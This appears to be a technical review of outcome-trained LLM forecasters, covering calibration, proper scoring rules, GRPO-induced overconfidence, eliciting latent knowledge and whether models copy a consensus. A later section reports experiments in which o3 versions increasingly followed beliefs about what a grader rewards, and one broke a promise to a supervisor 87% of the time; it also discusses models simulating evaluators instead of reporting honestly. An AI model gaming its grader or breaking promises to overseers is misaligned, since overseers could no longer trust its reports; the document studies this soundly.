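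Chandak and colleagues' plots show a clear improvement in OpenForecaster's calibration on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. Their "Brier score" is the RLCR reward, where higher is better, so their scores aren't comparable with the numbers in the table.

In FutureWorld, Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to 500 questions a day for eight days. The reward was the negative Brier score, and the models had to search the web before answering. Han and colleagues then tested the starting models and each day's versions on the same 500 new questions. In their plots, accuracy rises and both Brier score and ECE fall over the eight days. But the models could look up prediction-market prices, so they may have partly learned to find and use other people's forecasts.

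All these experiments began with post-trained models, though some of the papers call them "base" or "pretrained". Qwen3-32B had already been trained to follow instructions and reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was made by fine-tuning a base model on 800,000 examples of another model's reasoning. The gains therefore don't show that outcome training simply reverses the damage reported for human-feedback training. To test that, researchers would have to measure one model's calibration on the same questions after pretraining, after human-feedback training and after outcome training.

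### Calibration gains and discrimination gains

A lower Brier score can come from better calibration, better discrimination or both. *AlphaBet* (2026) makes a related distinction between an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the probability that all the available evidence supports and the probability supported by the evidence the model found. The reporting gap is the difference between that second probability and the one the model gives. Better searching can narrow the information gap, and a proper score rewards closing the reporting gap.

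The clearest measurements of both come from Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on 7,076 news questions and tested it on 965 others. They trained a separate copy with each of five proper scores, including these two:

| Version | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
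| Trained on the log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |

Calibration error fell by half or more, but AUROC rose by only 0.016 to 0.026. A rough calculation suggests that better calibration accounts for much of the improvement in Brier score. If the gap between forecast and frequency were the same size in every bin, the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score would equal ECE squared. For the version trained on the log score, this term would fall from 0.012 to 0.002, which is about half of the total Brier score improvement of 0.021.

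By the same calculation, calibration accounts for a little over half of Foresight Learning's improvement on both test sets, but only about a sixth of the improvement on Polymarket. These estimates are rough because the gaps vary from bin to bin. On Polymarket, combining seven forecasts may also have improved discrimination by averaging out random variation.

Part of the calibration gain may come from learning the base rate, which a model can do without learning anything about particular events. Only 27% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events for gpt-oss-120b happened, and the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the starting model did. A statistical correction to the starting model's forecasts might improve calibration by a similar amount.

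Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for comparing proper-score training with a separate calibrator, using the same model, data and computing budget for both. *Future-as-Label* compares the trained model with prompting and repeated sampling, but not with a recalibrated version of the starting model.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the improvement for gpt-oss-120b into bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low, information is the part of the forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is variation unrelated to what happens. Training on the Brier score gave the largest estimated gain in information. Training on the log score reduced noise much more than training on the Brier score did. This difference persisted when the team repeated both kinds of training with three random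 seeds, but small differences in overall performance disappeared.

OpenForecaster's data give more direct evidence of discrimination. In one comparison, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions. Its accuracy on the validation questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and its average RLCR score from −0.009 to 0.086. The RLCR score is accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score of the stated confidence, so the Brier score fell from 0.202 to 0.138.

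Before training, the model would have done better by stating 19.3% confidence every time, for a score of 0.156. After training, it did better than the 0.174 it would have scored by always stating 22.4%. The trained model's confidence must therefore have helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether calibration carries over to other tasks

Forecasting training also improved OpenForecaster's calibration on questions that have fixed answers instead of uncertain outcomes. Chandak and colleagues tested the model without news articles on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning and knowledge across many subjects. Calibration improved on all three, so the model hadn't just learned how often events in the news happen.

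These tests do resemble the training in an important way, since in both the model gives an answer and then a probability that it's right. The benefits carried over less well between question formats. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions barely improved the model's score on open-ended ones, and training only on open-ended questions didn't improve its performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on a mixture of the two was the best overall compromise.

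The Foresight Learning results support the same conclusion. Training on generated questions greatly improved calibration on human-written Metaculus questions, but ECE after training was still higher on these (0.104) than on generated questions (0.060). The smaller size of the Metaculus test set explains only a little of this difference.

Training improved OpenForecaster's calibration but didn't make its forecasts fully consistent with one another. Chandak and colleagues tested the model on sets of logically related questions about events up to 2028. On average, one measure of inconsistency fell by 15% and another by 4%, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives larger figures). But the model became worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, with this kind of inconsistency rising from 0.043 to 0.063 on the first measure.

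### Why a proper score can still fail

A proper score rewards honesty only on average, and the average difference between a good forecast and a bad one can be tiny compared with the effect of luck. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, only 0.04 worse. But on a single question, the 0.9 forecast scores 0.81 if the event doesn't happen and 0.01 if it does. So 70% of the time, the overconfident forecast scores better than the correct one, which gets 0.09.

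We can calculate roughly how many questions it takes for the difference to show. If the true chance is $p$ and the model says $q$, the extra penalty has a mean of $(q-p)^2$ and a standard deviation of $2|q-p|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For the mean to be two standard errors above zero, the number of independent questions must be about

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{(q-p)^2}.$$

This is 84 questions when $p=0.7$ and $q=0.9$, and about 1,340 when $q=0.75$. A few thousand questions are therefore enough to correct a model that is badly overconfident in general, but not small errors on particular kinds of question. Lee and colleagues point out that similar events are often rare, which makes the noise harder to average out.

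Training on more varied questions reduces this noise, but sampling more forecasts for each question doesn't remove it, because one outcome determines all their scores. Open-ended questions may also help, since a model with bad reasoning has about an even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly but will seldom guess a specific answer, such as the name of the next prime minister.

The choice of proper score also matters in practice, even though all proper scores have the same optimum. One of the five scores tested on gpt-oss-120b, called Beta(8,8), weights errors at 50% about 1,300 times as heavily as errors at 10%. Training on it reduced ECE from 0.110 to 0.095, while training on the log score reduced it to 0.043. Most of the events didn't happen, so many good forecasts were low, in the range where Beta(8,8) penalizes errors only lightly. This explanation seems plausible, though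 the comparison used only one training run per score.

### Drift toward 0% and 100%

Some reinforcement-learning methods also change the reward so that it is no longer proper. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that this division makes models overconfident when outcomes involve chance, while the algorithms PPO and RLOO left them calibrated.

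A short calculation shows why. Suppose the model's forecasts $q_i$ for one question lie close to their average $\bar q$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 or 0. The Brier reward of forecast $i$ differs from the group's average by approximately

$$2(y-\bar q)(q_i-\bar q).$$

The factor $y-\bar q$ makes an overconfident mistake costly. If forecasts average 0.9, it is 0.1 in size when the event happens and 0.9 when it doesn't. But the standard deviation of the rewards contains the same factor, so dividing by it leaves only the sign. If $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which forecast $i$ exceeds the group's average, its adjusted reward is $z_i$ when the event happens and $-z_i$ when it doesn't. For an event with a true chance of $p$, the average is

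$$p z_i-(1-p)z_i=(2p-1)z_i.$$

When $p$ is above 0.5, the highest forecast in the group gets the best average reward, however high the forecasts already are. Training therefore pushes forecasts towards 100%, and towards 0% when $p$ is below 0.5.

This matches what happened in the Polymarket experiment. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one response, the model concluded that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something". When Turtel, Franklin and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

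Some events are very unlikely, so extreme forecasts aren't always wrong. But it is a mistake to assign a probability of exactly zero to an event that is unlikely but possible.

Without division by the standard deviation, the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues added penalties for both, and for leaving out an explanation. Foresight Learning, OpenForecaster and the comparison of five proper scores also subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

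### Replacing single outcomes with win rates

For some events, researchers can remove much of the outcome noise directly. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. They first scored each forecast against the game's actual result, but this failed, partly because of noise. Every play in a game leads to the same final result, so there are far fewer independent outcomes than plays.

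Singh and colleagues then replaced each game's result with an estimate of how often teams in similar situations had won past games. If that rate is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.04 worse than a forecast of 0.7 every time, rather than only on average. The model therefore no longer gets a better score for overconfidence when the favorite wins.

Training on outcomes can also harm the model's reasoning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the update changes the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, including the reasoning before the forecast. Suppose a model gives a weak argument that a team has a 90% chance of winning, and the team wins. The update makes that argument more likely in future, even though the argument had nothing to do with the result. Singh et al. found that this kind of training made the reasoning incoherent. Xu et al. warn that rewards based on single outcomes can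 encourage reasoning that rationalizes the outcome.

Singh and colleagues tried two ways of training the model without updating it on reasoning tokens. The first had the model give a probability without reasoning. The second, a gradient mask, let the model reason but updated it only on the tokens of the final forecast. With direct prediction and the win-rate reward, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model that had no training on the task. With the mask, the model's reasoning continued to support its forecasts.

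The trained model learned to give well-calibrated probabilities, but it forecast no better overall than the general-purpose model or a simple table of past win rates. All three had the same Brier score. The betting market did slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game that the others lacked.

The method also needs many comparable past cases, which exist for football matches but not for a one-off election or peace negotiation. If the estimated win rate is wrong, the model learns the wrong probability, so the method replaces random noise with possible bias. A gradient mask protects the reasoning by not training it directly, which probably limits how much the model can learn about finding and weighing evidence.

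Training on single outcomes did work in the experiments on news questions, where updates also changed the models' reasoning. Those experiments used thousands of different events, and several of the models were badly calibrated at the start. Large calibration errors take far fewer outcomes to correct than small ones, which may be why noise did less harm in these experiments than in football.

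## What better calibration can and cannot show about belief

Outcome training made the forecasting models described above better calibrated. The hopeful interpretation is that such a model now reports its own belief, meaning an internal estimate of whether a claim is true that helps cause its output. A less hopeful interpretation is that it has learned to reproduce a consensus forecast, the probability a human crowd or prediction market would give, and to correct it where it is usually too high or too low.

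### The case for outcome training

The hopeful argument starts from what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a model's internal evidence supports a 40% chance that a new drug will pass its trial, but nearly everyone who writes about the drug, and the people who rate the model's answers, think the chance is 80%. Pretraining rewards predicting what people write, which is usually 80%. Human-feedback training rewards what raters find convincing, which is probably also 80%. But if the model's estimate is right and the reward is based on a Brier score computed from trial results, an answer of 80% scores on average 0.16 worse than an answer of 40%. Over many such questions, training should strengthen whatever connects the model's estimate to its output.

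The worry about imitation comes from a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some way to forecast the footage correctly. The developers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label.

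Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's picture of events into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, so they have the same training loss on every case that people label correctly. If the people labelling the cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

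Forecasting seems to offer a way around this problem. People can't label a hard question in advance, but they can usually look up the answer later. When the crowd was wrong, a model that simulates the crowd scores worse than one that reports a better estimate. Outcome training can therefore penalize a kind of imitation that the labels in the diamond example can't. This is the best reason to expect outcome training to favor a model's own estimate, but it applies only where the model has information that the crowd lacks or ignores.

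### Two kinds of judgment inside a model

Some alignment researchers expect very capable models to have one internal feature that tracks what a human would say about a claim and another that tracks what the model itself treats as true. The first helps to predict human text, and the second could help too, for example when a document already contains correct answers to a series of very hard questions and the model has to predict the next answer.

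If a model has only a few features like these, researchers might find them all and work out which one represents the model's own view. One proposal is to use questions that no person can judge. The feature for human opinion should then give a probability close to 50%, while the feature for the model's view could give one far from 50%.

Critics reply that people are often confident and wrong, especially when they think they have seen all the evidence. Researchers can address this by choosing questions on which people have no opinion. Another proposal is to check features for logical consistency. A feature that rates both "P" and "P implies Q" as true should also rate "Q" as true, and a feature representing a highly capable model's own view would presumably pass such checks more often than one representing human opinion.

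Two objections are more serious. First, a model could have a huge number of features that look like truth. For example, it might represent groups of claims that members of one political party accept. A combination of such groups could be right about most things and wrong about the party's dogmas, yet still treat every claim and its negation as opposites. Second, a model might never compute whether a given sentence is true, even if it uses the relevant knowledge for something else. A game-playing system, for example, can have superhuman concepts about its game without connecting any of them to language.

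These proposals all require looking inside the model. Calibration is much easier to measure, but it can't distinguish the two kinds of judgment.

### A perfectly calibrated copy

A forecast is calibrated whenever it equals the chance of the event given some body of information, however small. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let $I$ be the information, and let $q = P(Y=1 \mid I)$. Among all the occasions when the forecast is $q$, the event happens with frequency

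$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid q] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid I] \,\big|\, q\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[q \mid q] = q.$$

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, call such forecasts "ideal". The name is a little misleading, because a forecaster who knows only the base rate and always reports it is ideal in this sense. The information could also be only a market price. If a market is calibrated, a model that copies its prices is equally well calibrated on the same questions, even if it has no estimate of its own.

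Suppose half of a large set of questions have a 0.9 chance of resolving yes and the other half have a 0.3 chance. The crowd can't tell the two kinds apart. The table shows four ways of forecasting them.

| Forecaster | Forecasts for the two kinds of question | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies an overconfident crowd | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Copies a calibrated crowd | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
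| Tells the two kinds apart, calibrated | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Tells the two kinds apart, overconfident | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The forecasters in the second and third rows are both perfectly calibrated, and only the Brier score shows that one of them can tell which questions are more likely to resolve yes.

A better Brier score isn't enough either. Suppose a model copies a crowd that says 0.8, then learns from outcomes to say 0.6 instead. Its Brier score falls from 0.28 to 0.24 and its calibration error falls to zero, but it has learned nothing about which events will happen, because the correction requires only the crowd's track record. A model that is better calibrated than the crowd can't be copying the crowd's numbers unchanged, but it could still be copying them with a correction.

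In the forecasting experiments, better calibration often accounted for about half of the improvement in Brier score. That half is not evidence that a model reports its own belief, because a model could have gained it by correcting someone else's forecasts.

### Sincere and badly calibrated

A poorly calibrated model may still be reporting its belief. The overconfident forecaster in the last row of the table might sincerely believe the chances are 0.99 and 0.01. Her calibration error is almost as large as that of the model copying the overconfident crowd, but she bases her forecasts on her own evidence, and they have a better Brier score than those of the perfectly calibrated copying model.

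In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the speaker considers most likely. In their example, a football referee wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes, so when they accurately report that a goal was onside, he rules it offside. His call is honest but false. If he kept making confident calls this way all season, he would be badly calibrated even though he believed every call he made.

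If human-feedback training makes a model overconfident, it may have changed the model's internal estimates or how the model puts them into words. Calibration scores are the same in both cases. This is also true when training on resolved outcomes improves calibration.

### What a proper score rewards

A proper score rewards the best use of all the information a model has. Suppose one forecast $q_F$ is ideal for some information, and another forecast $q_G$ is ideal for the same information plus something extra. Their expected Brier scores are related by

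$$\mathbb{E}(Y-q_F)^2 = \mathbb{E}(Y-q_G)^2 + \mathbb{E}(q_G-q_F)^2.$$

In the example, the extra information moves each forecast by 0.3, from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3, which improves the expected score by $0.3^2 = 0.09$, from 0.24 to 0.15. Holzmann and Eulert prove that, under any strictly proper score, extra information improves the expected score of an ideal forecast as long as it sometimes changes the forecast.

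The model's information includes what it knows about the consensus. Suppose an event starts out with even odds, the model's own evidence would raise the chance to 0.7, and a calibrated crowd says 0.8. If the crowd has already taken the model's evidence into account, the best forecast is 0.8, and a proper score rewards copying the crowd. If the crowd's evidence is completely separate, the odds multiply to $\tfrac{7}{3}\times 4 \approx 9.3$, and the best forecast is about 0.90, higher than either forecast alone. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the general point that several calibrated forecasts together can contain information that none of them contains alone.

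The model should not report 0.7, the estimate it would have reached without the crowd, in either case. Outcome training rewards a model for departing from the consensus only when the model has relevant information that the consensus doesn't reflect. People probably have more information than current models on many questions in politics, business and sport, and copying the consensus is then the best policy.

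The reward for small departures from the consensus is also weak, and noise in single outcomes can hide it, just as it hides small calibration errors. Outcome training should therefore teach a model to depart mainly where the consensus makes large, recurring errors.

A forecast can be both imitated and believed. Someone who trusts the weather service and repeats its forecast of a 70% chance of rain normally believes that there is a 70% chance of rain. Unlike a recording of the forecast, she would change her estimate if she saw a storm arriving. The useful question about a model is how it would revise its forecast if given similar evidence that the forecast was wrong.

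### Accuracy where the model and the crowd disagree

A copy never disagrees with the original, so the informative questions are those where the model's forecast $q$ differs from the consensus $c$. If such events happen with frequency $p$, the model's expected advantage in Brier score is

$$(c-p)^2-(q-p)^2 = (q-c)(2p-c-q).$$

The model does better than the crowd when $p$ is on the model's side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. For example, if the crowd's forecast is 0.6 and the model's is 0.8, the model does better if more than 70% of these events happen. A model that copies the crowd and adds random errors will do worse than the crowd on average, because its disagreements are unrelated to the outcomes.

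The overall Brier score can hide this. If a model agrees with the market on 95% of questions, its total score will be close to the market's even if it is right about most of the rest. The crowd forecast also has to come from the same moment as the model's. A model with an extra day of news may beat the crowd only because the crowd hadn't yet seen that news.

A model can have useful information and still score worse than the crowd. Suppose the crowd gives each of a set of events a probability of 0.6, the model gives each 0.8, and 68% of them happen. The model's forecast was closer to 1 than the crowd's, as it should have been, but it was too high, and its Brier score is 0.008 worse. It therefore makes sense to test whether combining the two forecasts improves on the crowd's alone.

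### Information added to the consensus

A simple way to combine them is to start at the crowd's forecast and move some fraction $w$ of the way to the model's. The fraction that minimizes the Brier score is

$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-c)(q-c)]}{\mathbb{E}[(q-c)^2]}.$$

In the example where the model goes too far, $w$ is $0.08 \times 0.2 / 0.2^2 = 0.4$, and the combined forecast is exactly 0.68. If the model copies a calibrated crowd with random errors, $w$ is zero. It is also zero if the model simply exaggerates such a crowd's forecasts, because anyone who knows the crowd's forecast can work out the exaggerated one.

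The calculation is misleading if the crowd is miscalibrated. If the crowd's forecast is 0.8, the model's is 0.6 and 60% of the events happen, $w$ is 1, even though the model may only be correcting the crowd's usual error. To avoid this, researchers should recalibrate the crowd's forecasts on earlier questions before testing whether the model adds information.

Feinberg and Stewart proposed a stricter test in 2008, called cross-calibration, which measures how often events happen for each combination of forecasts. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 0.6. If 60% of the events happen whatever the model forecasts, the model adds no information to the crowd's forecast. If 90% happen when the model forecasts 0.9 and 30% happen when it forecasts 0.3, the model is cross-calibrated and the crowd isn't, though each is calibrated on its own. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) points out that the test reduces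 to ordinary calibration when there is only one forecaster.

Cross-calibration needs a great deal of data because some combinations of forecasts are rare. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated one forecaster who knew the true chances and another who had only part of the information. Each chose one of five probability ranges, which gives 25 combinations. The fully informed forecaster should pass the test, but she passed in only 11% of simulations with 10,000 outcomes and 85% with a million. The largest forecasting test in the previous section had 1,265 questions, so a combined forecast is a much more practical measure than full cross-calibration.

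A model that adds information to one consensus may still be imitating another. For example, it might beat a prediction market on medical questions by repeating what specialists wrote in journals that few traders read. Nor does failing to add information show that a model lacks beliefs. Two astronomers who calculate the date of an eclipse without copying each other will agree, so neither adds anything to the other's forecast.

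### Causal links from estimates to outputs

To distinguish calculation from copying, researchers need to find out what causes the model's forecast, and one way is to change the evidence. They could tell a model that the crowd gives a bill a 60% chance of passing, then show it a letter the crowd hasn't seen, in which the bill's sponsor withdraws support. A model that copies the crowd's current forecast would stay at 60%, whereas one that estimates the truth should go much lower. But a model that simulates a well-informed person would also go lower, as a person who had read the letter would, so this test can't rule out every kind of human simulator.

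A more direct approach is to change the model's internal state. If researchers can find separate internal estimates of whether the event will happen and of what people think, they can alter only the estimate of the event. If the forecast changes accordingly, that estimate helps to cause the forecast, as the definition of belief requires. Altering the estimate of human opinion is less informative on its own, because a good forecaster also considers other people's opinions.

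This test works only if the model has an internal estimate of the truth in situations where its output might follow something else. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) sets out three possibilities for a model that can write as different characters, some truthful and some not. The model may represent each character's knowledge only when writing as that character. It may represent every character's knowledge all the time, so that researchers could read the truthful character's answer while the model writes as an untruthful one. Or it may keep one central representation of the truth, or of what a typical character would think, and alter its output to suit the context.

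Showing that the internal state affects the output isn't enough. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas from 197 proposals for getting a direct translator instead of a human simulator. One idea is to compare two situations in which the camera footage is identical but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator would give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state.

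A dishonest reporter could still do well under this scheme. It could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. Its answers would change with the internal state but have no reliable connection to the diamond.

Another proposal tests whether changing one answer changes related answers consistently. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later steps of the computation, and check the answers to other questions. In a forecasting model, an edit that raises the estimated chance of a candidate's victory should also lower her rival's chance and change forecasts about the policies each would pursue. If only the edited number changes, researchers may have found something that controls the output but doesn't estimate anything.

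### A forecast of the event or of the grader

In outcome training, the reward comes from a grader, the process that records an outcome and scores the response. A model could therefore learn to predict the grader's behavior instead of the event itself.

There is evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe a grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy writes in the style its grader supposedly prefers,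 the model is following its beliefs about the grader rather than a general preference for one style.

The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, increased during training. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

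Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause, because predicting what the grader will reward helps in almost any task. But their evidence on how this changes during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and they didn't test forecasting. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

In forecasting, there is much less room for the grader and the truth to differ. If the question is who will win an election, a model can predict what the grader will record only by predicting who will win. Suppose the grader records the wrong outcome at random with probability $e$. The best forecast of its record is then

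$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e = p+e(1-2p).$$

For an event with a 0.9 chance, if 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the best forecast changes from 0.9 to 0.892, which hardly matters. If 10% are recorded wrongly, it changes to 0.82. An error rate that high is plausible only for vague questions, such as whether relations between two countries will "improve".

Predictable errors are more of a problem. If a grader relies on press releases, and companies often announce products they fail to deliver, a forecaster scores best by giving the chance of a press release rather than the chance of delivery. More generally, Friedl and colleagues prove under idealized assumptions that if an evaluator makes mistakes an agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly.

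Even a perfect record of outcomes leaves some uncertainty about what the model has learned. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in another situation, a training method that selects only for performance may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this, and a direct estimate of the truth might well be easier for a model to learn. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 experiments, makes a similar point about situations where there is no grader or where grading no longer affects the model.

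The difference would matter most for questions that nobody can resolve, such as whether an economic policy caused a past recession. For these questions, what is true and what a grader would record can be very different, and good calibration on elections and product launches doesn't show which one the model would report. Researchers could adapt the o3 method to study this. They could teach one copy of a forecasting model that its grader counts an announced product as delivered, teach another copy that it doesn't, and ask both how likely the product is to reach customers. An honest forecaster would give the same answer in both cases.

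### Whether a model can have beliefs

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. The most common view, as Friedl and colleagues summarize it, is that a belief is a mental attitude toward the truth of a proposition, but accounts differ on what that involves. Representationalists look for an internal state that stands for the proposition. Dispositionalists look at behavior, so a model that consistently answers, plans and bets as if an event were 90% likely might count as believing it. Others warn that describing AI systems as having beliefs risks treating them too much like people.

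For a dispositionalist, a model's forecasts and its responses to new evidence across many situations could be enough to establish a belief. A representationalist requires an internal state of the right kind, so a model that reliably beat the crowd might still lack the belief its forecast expresses.

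## Whether outcome-trained forecasts depart from the consensus

If outcome training teaches a model to report its own estimate, its forecasts should sometimes differ from the human consensus, and those differences should help predict outcomes. The best-known sign that an outcome-trained model forecasts independently comes from the forecasting company Mantic, but it concerns independence from other models rather than from people.

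### A model that differs from other models

In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in March 2026, Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?". The questions dated from August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Before training, research agents gathered information on each question and wrote it into a fixed prompt. The model then described when the event was likely to happen next as a weighted mixture of scenarios, which determined the probability that it would happen before the deadline.

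The reward was the Brier score, and training omitted standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded.

The test used new yes-or-no questions from the AI tournament that Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus's baseline score for a forecast that gave probability $p$ to the actual outcome is

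$$100\,(1+\log_2 p).$$

A forecast scores 0 if it gives the actual outcome a probability of 50%, 100 if it gives 100%, and −100 if it gives 25%. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Without Mantic's research and tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

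Mantic then looked for the combination of models that gave the best average of five forecasts. The best combination used two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro helped little because their forecasts were so similar. Only Grok 4 was harder to replace than the trained model.

The trained model's errors must therefore differ usefully from the other models' errors, but it could still be imitating people. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both give an event 50%, a prediction market gives it 70%, and the market is usually right. A model that copied the market would differ from the other two and get a large weight. Mantic measured how far each model's forecasts were from Gemini 3 Pro's, not from human forecasts.

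The size of the gain is also a little uncertain because some training questions dated from after the test period, and their prompts or outcomes could have contained information about the test events.

It is still unusual for a model's forecasts to differ from those of other models. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 Polymarket questions without news or prices. The correlation between different models' squared errors averaged 0.42 on events before 2025 and 0.62 on events after June 2025, which the Claude models were less likely to have memorized.

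### Agreement after preference training

Preference training seems to make a model's answers more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran the same model several times on pairs of TruthfulQA answers, one right and one wrong, and measured how strongly the errors correlated between runs. Adding DPO to the supervised version of Tülu 3 raised this correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter one. A later stage of verifiable-reward training raised the smaller model's correlation only to 0.83, a change within the margin of error.

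Begin and colleagues convert these correlations into an effective number of forecasters. Suppose $N$ forecasters' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

Averaging $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent forecasters would give a variance of $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

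$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Ten runs of the smaller model are equivalent to about 1.7 independent forecasters before DPO and 1.2 after it. For the larger model, the figures are 1.9 and 1.3. Extra runs barely help, because this equivalent number, $N_{\text{eff}}$, cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

It is tempting to put this next to Mantic's result and conclude that preference training makes models conform while outcome training makes them independent. But Mantic compared different models, whereas Begin and colleagues compared runs of a single model, and those runs agree more whenever training sharpens the model's probabilities. If the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly is $p_i$, with an average of $\bar p$, the correlation between two independent runs is

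$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

In the earlier example, a reward raised a model's confidence in its preferred answer from 0.7 to 0.945, while that answer stayed right on 70% of questions. This raises the correlation between runs from 0.14 to 0.76, even though the model's preferred answers are unchanged and the reward gave it no information about what people think.

Temperature has a similar effect. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54. They consider temperature a contributor and DPO the main cause, but the two explanations overlap because DPO can act much like a lower temperature.

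The accuracy figures also suggest that DPO did not make the models imitate people more. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are often popular misconceptions, so a model that copied people more closely should have got more questions wrong. Instead, accuracy rose after DPO from 64% to 67% for the smaller model and from 68% to 78% for the larger one. A direct test for copying would require comparing the models' errors with people's errors on the same questions.

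### What models do with a market price

Models that are given the consensus mostly follow it. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news and the same current prices from the prediction market Kalshi. On a sample of 100 events, they also tried leaving out the news, the prices or both. Models did best with both and worst with neither, but they did almost as well with prices alone as with both.

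The models' forecasts were generally close to the market's but less extreme. When the market probability was near 100% for an event that did happen, Llama 4 Scout in particular seldom gave a probability as high.

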